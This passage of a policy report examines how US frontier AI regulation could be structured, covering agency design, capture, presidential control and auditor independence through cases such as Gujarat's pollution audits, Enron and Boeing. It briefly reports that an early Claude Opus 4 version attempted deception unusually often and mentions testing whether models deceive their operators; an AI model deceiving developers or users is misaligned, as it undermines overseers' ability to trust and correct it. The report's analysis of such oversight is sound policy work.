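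Congress can avoid some of these disputes by giving an agency explicit discretion. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets the Under Secretary define what counts as a major change to a model. A judge would check that the definition stayed within this grant and that the Under Secretary had good reasons for it, but would not substitute another definition. The same approach could work for the computing threshold, although the July bill lets the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it.

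*Loper Bright* poses the biggest problem for the plan to rely on existing agencies, because Congress wrote their laws long before frontier models existed. The FTC could argue that releasing an untested model is an "unfair" practice, but judges would no longer have to defer to that reading. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also expected clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance.

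### How regulators get captured

A captured regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, for example when officials avoid embarrassing companies they hope to work for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But some officials gain by being strict. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed off their skills.

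This danger is greatest for CAISI and for any new agency that regulates only frontier AI. Their technical staff could often double their pay by leaving, and a handful of developers would be the obvious employers. Congress could make officials wait a year before joining a company they had regulated, but some good candidates would then never apply. Rejecting people who had worked for developers would do just as much harm. Burns came from Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, CAISI's former head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI.

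Regulators can also come to depend on what companies tell them. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully explain to the agency how forcefully a new control system could push the plane's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress had removed the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but that was not enough to prevent the failure.

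A new AI agency would at first depend on developers for technical knowledge, as state offices already do. If only Quarry's engineers understand why a test score fell from 46 to 38, an official has to accept their explanation or find someone who can check it. The weapons laboratories and the National Security Agency rely less on developers for knowledge of bombs and hacking, but they still need help to understand how a particular company trains its models.

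Commerce's duty to promote American business could also lead to capture. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict because it leased offshore oilfields and collected billions of dollars from them while also enforcing safety on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 workers, the department split up the office. California has a milder version of this conflict because large AI companies in the state bring in tax revenue.

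Companies that can reach the president directly may not need to capture a regulator. Transformer describes the decisions on Anthropic's models as a contest for influence among business leaders and senior officials. The White House's Super Intelligence Force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A chief executive who persuades one of them could change policy without a public hearing. Private verifiers have another problem, since they may depend on developers for their fees.

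### Protection without job security

A president who controls a regulator could use it to punish one company or to protect another. Courts are much better at stopping unfair punishment than favoritism. If an agency suspended Quarry 5 without good evidence, Quarry could sue, and a judge could overturn the order as arbitrary. If the agency ignored a dangerous model from a company that the president liked, a lawsuit would probably fail, because since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges should not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

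Published criteria help discourage both unjustified restrictions and failures to act. Suppose a formal rule requires a filter on any model that scores above 40 on a chemistry test. An official who restricted a model with a score of 12 would have to explain why in court. If the official ignored a score of 46, the agency could still escape a lawsuit, but anyone who knew the score could see that it had broken its own rule. The criteria do little good if the scores are secret, so Congress could require the tester to publish a summary of each evaluation within 30 days, with dangerous details removed. Judges enforce a specific duty like this more readily than a general duty to keep the public safe.

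Reports to Congress are weaker but still useful. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and it still had not resumed in November. Lawmakers could get a firmer answer if the law required the reports and tied part of the agency's budget to delivering them.

Congress cannot punish a regulator by cutting its budget if the regulator is funded by fees or other guaranteed income. Such funding gives it much less protection from the president. The CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most work and told the Fed that the bureau did not need its next payment. Fees from AI companies would also increase the risk of capture, especially if a few developers paid most of them.

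A fixed term has some value even when the president can end it early. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term and no protection from dismissal. When Trump dismissed James Comey in the fourth year of Comey's term, the political reaction led to the appointment of a special counsel. The head of an AI regulator would be less famous, and dismissing them might do a president less political damage. The Senate's power to confirm a successor is a more dependable check, although presidents can often get around it for months by using an acting head.

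The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to agree, before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and every decision needs four votes. The president's party then needs at least one vote from the other side. But if the president dismisses both members from the other party, the remaining three can't decide anything, which would suit a president who wanted no AI regulation. The National Labor Relations Board was unable to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox and left it with too few members.

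Such voting rules would also be dangerous in an emergency, since four commissioners might not agree in time to stop a model that someone was using to build a weapon. Congress could apply the rules only to slower decisions, such as changing the safety criteria, and let one official issue a short-term emergency order that expired unless the commission approved it.

After *Slaughter*, the possible federal homes for an AI regulator differ less in how well they can resist a president than they did when most older proposals appeared. They still differ a good deal in expertise, how soon they could start, and how exposed they are to capture. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence beside them.

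| Home | Expertise | Start-up time | Insulation from the president | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sector regulators | Strong in their own fields: the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. Weak on frontier models | None for existing powers, but Congress would have to authorise mandatory tests before release | Low: the president can dismiss the FDA's head and, since *Slaughter*, the FTC's commissioners | Medium: the FDA negotiates its fees with drug companies, but frontier developers are a small part of what it oversees |
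| Commerce Department office | Good but thin: CAISI tests unreleased models on about $15 million a year | Short for testing, which CAISI already does. Probably over a year for rules, as with the semiconductor programme | Low: the White House removed Burns after four days | High: the department promotes American exports, and technical staff could double their pay at a developer |
| Separate agency | None at first: it would have to recruit against the same pay gap | About a year to open and 18 months to a first major rule, going by the CFPB | Low to medium: Senate confirmation and voting rules remain, but probably not protection from dismissal | Medium: it would have no duty to promote AI, but it would rely on a few companies for knowledge and recruits |
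| Energy and security agencies | Strong on weapons and hacking, less so on whether AI agents deceive their operators | Short for testing: the NSA's director already selects models for voluntary review | Low: their heads serve at the president's will, and secrecy hides political pressure | Medium: they want to use the models that they would be testing |
| White House task force | Borrowed from member agencies | Very short: the current one adopted its charter 16 days after the September accord | None: senior members of the administration run it | High: Transformer describes business leaders influencing White House decisions on models |
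| State offices | Limited: disaster and financial agencies do the work, probably without classified information | Three months from signature to force in California, about a year in New York | High: the president cannot dismiss state officials, though Congress can override state laws | Medium: they rely on what developers report, and California also collects tax from them |
| Licensed private verifiers | Potentially strong, because they can pay market salaries, but few exist | Up to about 21 months under the FRONTIER Act, if officials meet the deadline for rules | Medium: the president cannot dismiss their staff, but federal officials control their licences | High if developers choose and pay them |

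## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the July FRONTIER Act, Quarry, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, would hire the firm that audits its compliance. If Quarry became very large, it would also hire the licensed verifier that judges its safeguards. The six companies that promised the White House they would engage auditors by 31 December are also hiring their own.

An auditor that reports bad news can lose the client to a more lenient rival, just as a licensed verifier can. The best direct test of a remedy involved factories in India.

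### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required many of its dirtier factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

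The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

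The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment:** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
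- **Rechecks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

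Under the old rules, auditors' reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles from their boilers, but rechecks found 59% above it. Auditors also favoured readings that looked plausible. They reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

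The new rules reduced those false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But some dishonesty remained. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the limit for particle emissions from boilers, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one factory to another.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

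The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close factories, or cut off their power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed what factories did when the regulator was likely to act on them. The size of the average effect is less certain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

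### Which part of the package worked?

Each factory got either all four parts or none, so the experiment measured their combined effect but not the effect of any single part. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues thought some would fail alone. For example, paying auditors centrally does little if factories can still choose a lenient one, and assigning auditors at random does little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

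The evidence for two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution fell for most of the previous year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. This is a comparison over time, so something else that changed at the same moment could explain the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if the colleges had recently rechecked their work there, presumably because the auditors had learned that rechecks could happen anywhere.

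Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the factories under the new rules. The same firms reported differently depending on who hired, paid and checked them, which rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

AI audits differ from this setting in two ways. The study supplied the money in the pool, so it didn't test whether the factories would have resisted a compulsory fee. Pollution can also be measured a second time, whereas some AI audits depend on judgment. Rechecks suit compliance audits well, because a second auditor could read Quarry's logs and confirm that its chemistry filter was off on 12 March. But two honest experts may disagree about whether the filter is good enough. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the second expert, they would learn to predict that expert's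 opinion instead of giving their own.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Financial audit is the most common model for AI audit, and American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

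Enron then complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt that December, weeks after it admitted overstating its profits by almost $600 million since 1997.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which took the choice of auditor away from a company's managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. The act also banned auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, and required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of each audit every five years. If a company hires a member of its audit team as a top finance executive, the audit firm generally cannot audit that company for a year.

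The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Companies and brokers pay for the board through compulsory fees, so it does not depend on contracts with the firms it inspects.

US public companies still hire and pay their own auditors, even after the Enron scandal. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board took it up again in 2011 and dropped it after strong opposition from companies.

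In its 2024 inspections, the board found that in 39% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the figure was 20%, down from 26%. The board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion doesn't mean the company's accounts were false. There are no comparable figures from before 2002, so these can't be used to measure how much the act helped. But these auditors still often fall short, even though they have professional licences, detailed standards and regular inspections, which AI auditors mostly lack.

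Audit firms can also game inspections. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect to tidy those files first. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. Gujarat's rechecks were much harder to prepare for because they came without warning.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, accounting writer Germer (2026) applies this history to the FRONTIER Act. Germer calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without "truly independent verification" and records made at the time of the events. Records made at the time matter to an auditor's independence as well as its accuracy. If Quarry wrote its test log months after the tests, even a stubborn auditor would have to rely on the company's version.

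### Boeing's own certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration has long let aircraft makers' employees check designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to the agency even though their employers paid them. Under the system Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing's managers selected and supervised them.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed. A House committee later found that about 45 FAA employees oversaw a Boeing unit of 1,500 people. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's members who responded reported perceiving potential "undue pressure".

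An outside AI auditor would have more freedom than a Boeing engineer, who could end their career at the company by delaying a plane. Boeing is therefore a closer precedent for a developer's internal safety team than for an outside auditor. But it shows the danger of relying on private checkers when the government has too few people to oversee them, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), is about the size of the FAA's Boeing office or smaller.

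Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve each person Boeing appoints to the unit, and managers who interfere with the unit's work can face fines. Boeing still pays the unit's staff. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new planes, but only in alternate weeks, with the FAA's own inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA can then roughly compare the two sets of checks, though Boeing's staff know which weeks are theirs.

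### Who pays today's AI evaluators?

No US law yet requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor, so the existing evaluators have found money in different ways.

| Organisation | What it does | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests how well models carry out long tasks and whether they could become dangerous | Donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project in 2024. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits |
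| Apollo Research | Tests whether models deceive their developers or users | Philanthropic grants at first, and later commercial work as well |
| Irregular | Tests models' hacking skills and developers' security | Customers, who have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and $80 million from investors, announced in 2025 |
| AVERI | Designs standards for AI audits but doesn't conduct them | Donations, about $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026. Donors included the nonprofit Fathom and some employees of AI companies |

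OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. The FRONTIER Act would give compliance auditors the same protection. In both cases, a company could still use this year's results to decide whether to hire the same assessor or auditor next year.

An evaluator that refuses payment is under less pressure from a developer, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms, because it needs the developer's permission to test models before release and sometimes to publish the results. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, and that this was not true of the other reports on its website.

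Apollo's findings have often appeared in developers' documents. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had attempted deception unusually often. That is a good sign of Anthropic's openness, but the company was releasing a later version at the same time and could say that it had largely fixed the problem. Readers can't tell how often developers omit unwelcome findings.

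A contract can also require that the funder be kept secret. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models, with money from OpenAI. Epoch AI later said its contract had kept it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know OpenAI was involved.

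Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made an early case for a different approach in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which drew on audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They distinguished reviewers whom a company hires from outsiders, such as journalists and academic researchers, who choose their own targets and owe the company nothing. Outsiders are more likely to look where a company would prefer they didn't, but they usually have little access, and the company may threaten to sue them. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits alone would not hold companies to account, and that the institutions around audits need as much attention, including how auditors qualify and what has to happen after they report.

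### The FRONTIER Act's independence rules

The July bill bars a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would count, but a $10 million consulting contract might not. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned more than half of its Enron fees from consulting. The bill also lets the same firm audit a developer indefinitely, and it lets the developer replace an auditor after a bad report without giving a reason.

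The auditor's report would have to name everyone who worked on the audit, and describe any conflicts of interest and how the firm handled them. But the report would go to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers who learned that Quarry's lead auditor had once worked at Quarry could treat the findings with more caution, but disclosure would not make the auditor less afraid of losing the contract.

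The House of Representatives text leaves most of the rules for licensed verifiers to the new Under Secretary of Commerce. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The person in charge of each assessment would sign a statement that the verifier had no conflicts of interest. The section on verifiers doesn't repeat the ban on tying fees to results, although verifiers would do the more important job. The Under Secretary could add the ban by rule.

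The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the licensed verifiers were and what threatened that independence, and would recommend changes. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before any verifier had finished an assessment. The bill doesn't ask it to study the compliance auditors. Later reports could still be useful, for example by showing that one verifier earned 80% of its income from one developer, but Congress would have to act on them.

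In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the July bill, Trahan reports that AVERI wants the sponsors to clarify "some of the auditing provisions". Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praises the idea of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" in the same collection. That description is too generous, because the bill grants near-total immunity from lawsuits.

### How each remedy changes the incentive

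Suppose that an audit firm called Plumbline has four clients, including Quarry. Each pays it $4 million a year, of which $1 million is profit, and would normally stay for another five years. Plumbline discovers that Quarry left its chemistry filter off for 30 days. If Plumbline reports this, there is a 50% chance that Quarry will switch to another auditor, and a 20% chance that each of the other three clients will. The expected cost of honesty, in lost profit, is:

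(0.5 × $5 million) + (3 × 0.2 × $5 million) = $5.5 million

If Plumbline keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance that someone will find out and that it will lose all four clients:

0.02 × $20 million = $0.4 million

On these numbers, an auditor that cares only about money will hide the breach. The table shows what happens under other arrangements. In the second row, Plumbline also makes $2 million a year in profit from advising Quarry. Rechecks raise the chance of discovery to 20% in the last row and in the row for rechecks alone.

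| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry chooses and pays Plumbline | $5.5 million | $0.4 million | Hiding, by $5.1 million |
| The same, but Quarry also buys consulting | $10.5 million | $0.6 million | Hiding, by $9.9 million |
| Fees go through a common pool, but Quarry still chooses | $5.5 million | $0.4 million | Hiding, by $5.1 million |
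| Quarry must change auditors after one more year | $3.5 million | $0.3 million | Hiding, by $3.2 million |
| Quarry chooses, with rechecks | $5.5 million | $4 million | Hiding, by $1.5 million |
| Government assigns auditors, without rechecks | Nothing | $0.4 million | Reporting, by $0.4 million |
| Government assigns auditors, with rechecks | Nothing | $4 million | Reporting, by $4 million |

A conflict-of-interest rule that banned consulting would move Plumbline from the second row to the first. This would be a large improvement, but Plumbline would still do better by hiding the breach. The FRONTIER Act's ban on results-based fees removes the crudest kind of pressure, a bonus for a clean report, but it does not change the first row either.

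Rotation reduces the value of keeping Quarry happy, but it does nothing about the other three clients. It could also make a reputation for leniency more valuable, because Plumbline would have to find new clients more often. Gujarat's old rules limited an audit firm to three years at the same factory, and auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. Rotation has another drawback in a technical field, since each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

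A pool of fees makes it practical to assign auditors, though it changes nothing if Quarry still picks its own. If Quarry paid an assigned auditor directly, it could pay late or dispute the hours. A pool also lets officials set a fee high enough for real testing. This mattered in Gujarat, where the market price of an audit was below the cost of the work.

Assignment is the only change in the table that makes honesty more profitable for the auditor without rechecks, but the margin is small. Quarry could overcome it by hinting at a $1 million consulting job after the assignment ended. With rechecks, the job would have to be worth more than $4 million. Quarry might still find that worthwhile, because it could be fined up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act for leaving the filter off. The law would therefore also have to ban such jobs and punish secret payments.

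These results depend on the invented numbers. If Quarry and the other clients were very unlikely to leave, rechecks alone would be enough. An audit firm with hundreds of clients might also value its reputation more than any one contract. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors can have better reasons to be careful in markets with a few big firms, but point out that this has not been enough in the United States. Andersen, for example, chose to keep Enron as a client even though it had thousands of others.

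Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. This is similar to a recheck, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do it. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the rechecks never audited the same class of factory themselves, so they had no clients to protect. The bill provides no recheck for the yearly compliance audits of smaller developers.

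### Who would assign the auditors?

Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would have the government, rather than developers, choose the auditors. This would increase auditors' independence more than any other version of the bill, and companies will probably resist it more than any other part of the Gujarat package. The details depend on the bill text, which was still to come when Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement on 19 November. The most important details are whether an official would pick each auditor or draw one at random, and whether the developer would still pay the auditor directly.

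An official who picks auditors could misuse that power. A president who disliked Quarry could have it matched with the harshest auditor every year, while a favoured rival got the gentlest. This is plausible because staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the same department would run the assignments if the revision keeps the new office there. A public random draw would leave officials much less room for favouritism, but they would still decide which firms could enter, so the entry criteria would have to be public too.

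A draw also works only if there are enough auditors. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, and one of them has advised Quarry in the past year, Quarry knows it will get one of the other two. ARI expects the private market in the July bill to take years to set up. In the meantime, the government could do some audits itself, or assign specialists from several small organisations to work as one team.

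Auditors would also need longer assignments than those in Gujarat, where a firm could visit a factory for a day and take its samples. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than one year when an auditor has to invest in learning about a client. This would apply to a frontier developer. Congress could, for example, assign Plumbline to Quarry for three years, let neither side end the assignment without the regulator's consent, and bar Plumbline from working for Quarry in any other role for two years afterwards. The developer would lose its main threat, which is to dismiss the auditor, and the auditor would have time to understand the company before the assignment ended.

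If auditors were assigned at random, they would no longer compete for clients, so a lazy auditor would keep getting work. Gujarat addressed this by paying accurate auditors more. For compliance audits, the government could copy this fairly directly by rechecking a sample of the factual findings and giving the most accurate firms more assignments.

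## What the auditor measures a company against

Random assignment and rechecks can make an auditor more honest, but even an honest auditor needs a standard to measure the company against. Under California's S.B. 53, that standard is mostly the developer's own promises. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the law as holding developers "legally accountable to their own commitments". A developer that promises less is therefore held to a weaker standard. The yearly audits in Illinois's S.B. 315 and in the FRONTIER Act, which has not passed, also rely largely on a framework that the developer wrote.

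### One framework, two verdicts

Suppose Quarry, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, regrets promising to switch on a filter whenever a model scores above 40 in its chemistry trial with beginners, and replaces that promise with an easier one. Staff will ask each new model 200 multiple-choice questions about toxic chemicals, and will add a filter only if the model gets more than 90% right. A review team will sign off before release.

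Quarry 6 answers 168 questions correctly, or 84%, so Quarry releases it without a filter. A compliance auditor and an adequacy assessor then examine the release:

| | Compliance auditor | Adequacy assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Quarry asked all 200 questions nine days before release | The questions cover textbook knowledge, not whether the model can guide someone through a synthesis |
| The limit | 84% is below 90% | Professional chemists average 75%, so a model can beat them and still need no filter |
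| The conditions | The framework allows no search tool, and Quarry used none | With a search tool and more time to reason, the model scores 94% |
| The sign-off | All five reviewers signed | None of the five had seen any evidence about beginners |
| Verdict | Full compliance | Inadequate: 6 of 40 beginners produced a workable plan with the model, and none of 40 did without it |

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the FRONTIER Act, compares the two kinds of review to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance that a student has answered the question but needs much longer to judge the argument.

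The bill would offer some protection against weak frameworks, because the Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements and review them every year. If those requirements included a trial with beginners, Quarry could not drop it. But the House of Representatives text mainly requires a developer to explain how it chooses its risk thresholds and tests against them. The text doesn't set the thresholds, and the Under Secretary's requirements might not either.

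The text would also let Quarry rewrite its framework at any time, provided it published a justification within 30 days of a major change. Quarry could therefore raise a limit and release a model the next day, before publishing its justification. The compliance auditor could recommend better ways of making sure that Quarry follows its framework, but would not have to judge the framework itself. If Quarry were still below the bill's top tier, it would get only the favourable verdict.

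### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

A licensed verifier would assess a model against the bill's formula, not only against the developer's own promises. Under the formula, a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The Office of Rep. Trahan calls this the benchmark for the assessment.

To apply it literally, a verifier has to put benefits and deaths on the same scale. Suppose Plumbline, Quarry's verifier, estimates that Quarry 6 will bring $20 billion of benefits a year. It thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. It values each life at $13 million, roughly the figure that US transport officials use when they weigh safety rules. The expected harm is:

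0.001 × 100,000 × $13 million = $1.3 billion

The benefits are 15 times larger, so Quarry 6 passes easily. A second verifier accepts every figure except the probability, which it puts at one in 50:

0.02 × 100,000 × $13 million = $26 billion

Now the model fails. The verifiers have no test that can establish which probability is right, because the probability depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, how capable they are, and whether the police would stop them. The estimate of benefits is also uncertain, because Plumbline would have to predict what customers will do with the model and subtract what they could have done with a rival's.

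Even with perfect figures, the benchmark has some strange results. At $20 billion of benefits, Quarry 6 would pass with up to a 1.5% yearly chance of the attack, or about one every 65 years, and a more useful model could pass with an even higher chance. The benchmark also compares only total benefits with total harm, so once the benefits are larger, a developer doesn't have to take further precautions, however cheap. If a $10 million filter would halve the $1.3 billion of expected harm, Quarry could still meet the benchmark without it.

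The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some harms. It covers only single incidents above the bill's thresholds for casualties or property damage, and it excludes harm from information that is available elsewhere in a similar form. A verifier would therefore have to estimate how much Quarry 6 adds to what a determined person could find without it.

A verifier could apply the benchmark without such precise numbers in a clear case, such as when testers find that an unfiltered model greatly helps beginners make a nerve agent and its main benefit is better marketing copy. Close cases need more specific criteria, which the Under Secretary could set through the bill's minimum requirements for assessments, for example by limiting how many beginners may succeed in a standard trial. Without such limits, verifiers could apply very different tests under what Fathom praises as "one public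 standard."

ARI objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to developers when they decide whether to release a risky model. If a verifier later disagreed, that would not by itself reverse the release.

### What the existing standards cover

Companies and auditors already have some standards to use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It describes four activities: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. An auditor could use it to conclude that Quarry has made someone responsible for chemical risks and has a process for measuring them, but could not use it to judge whether 90% is a sensible limit.

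ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, including risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers. Unlike NIST's framework, it allows a company to earn a certificate from an outside body. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. A certificate means a company's management system met the requirements within a stated scope. Quarry could earn one with its multiple-choice test if it chose the test through a proper process, kept records and followed up on problems.

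The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a safety standard for frontier models. Signing it is voluntary, but doing so gives developers a way to show they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and test against them before release. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

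An auditor using the code could therefore conclude that Quarry set measurable limits, tested its model properly and followed its own release rule. The developer still proposes the limits, but EU officials can challenge them. The code also covers more than the FRONTIER Act. According to CSIS, EU rules have lower computing thresholds than US bills and cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

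*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem of how much confidence a reader should have in an auditor's conclusion. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between the company's documents and its practice |
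| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The auditor repeated the company's tests and got the same results, and the company followed its release rule | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

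Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. If Quarry gave its model a new search tool, for instance, a finding from the previous week might no longer hold.

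A high assurance level doesn't make the standard stricter. At level 4, an auditor could be almost certain that Quarry asked its 200 questions, but Quarry 6 would still help beginners make a toxic agent. This is why Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check a company against regulations and industry best practices as well as its own policies, and would let them choose their own measures.

### New York City's compulsory audits

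The main US experience with compulsory AI audits comes from hiring. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to hire an independent auditor every year if they use certain automated tools to choose job candidates or promote staff. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and race. If a tool advances 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.7. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking others.

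For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits as if applying for jobs. They checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers with jobs open in the city. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the whole city.

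These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether it does. If two companies use the same software, one can be exempt because it says it gives more weight to interviews. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

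The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But some auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for audits and then not published them. Withholding an audit could be rational, because a bad ratio might help someone sue for discrimination, while the city fines employers at most $1,500 per violation per day.

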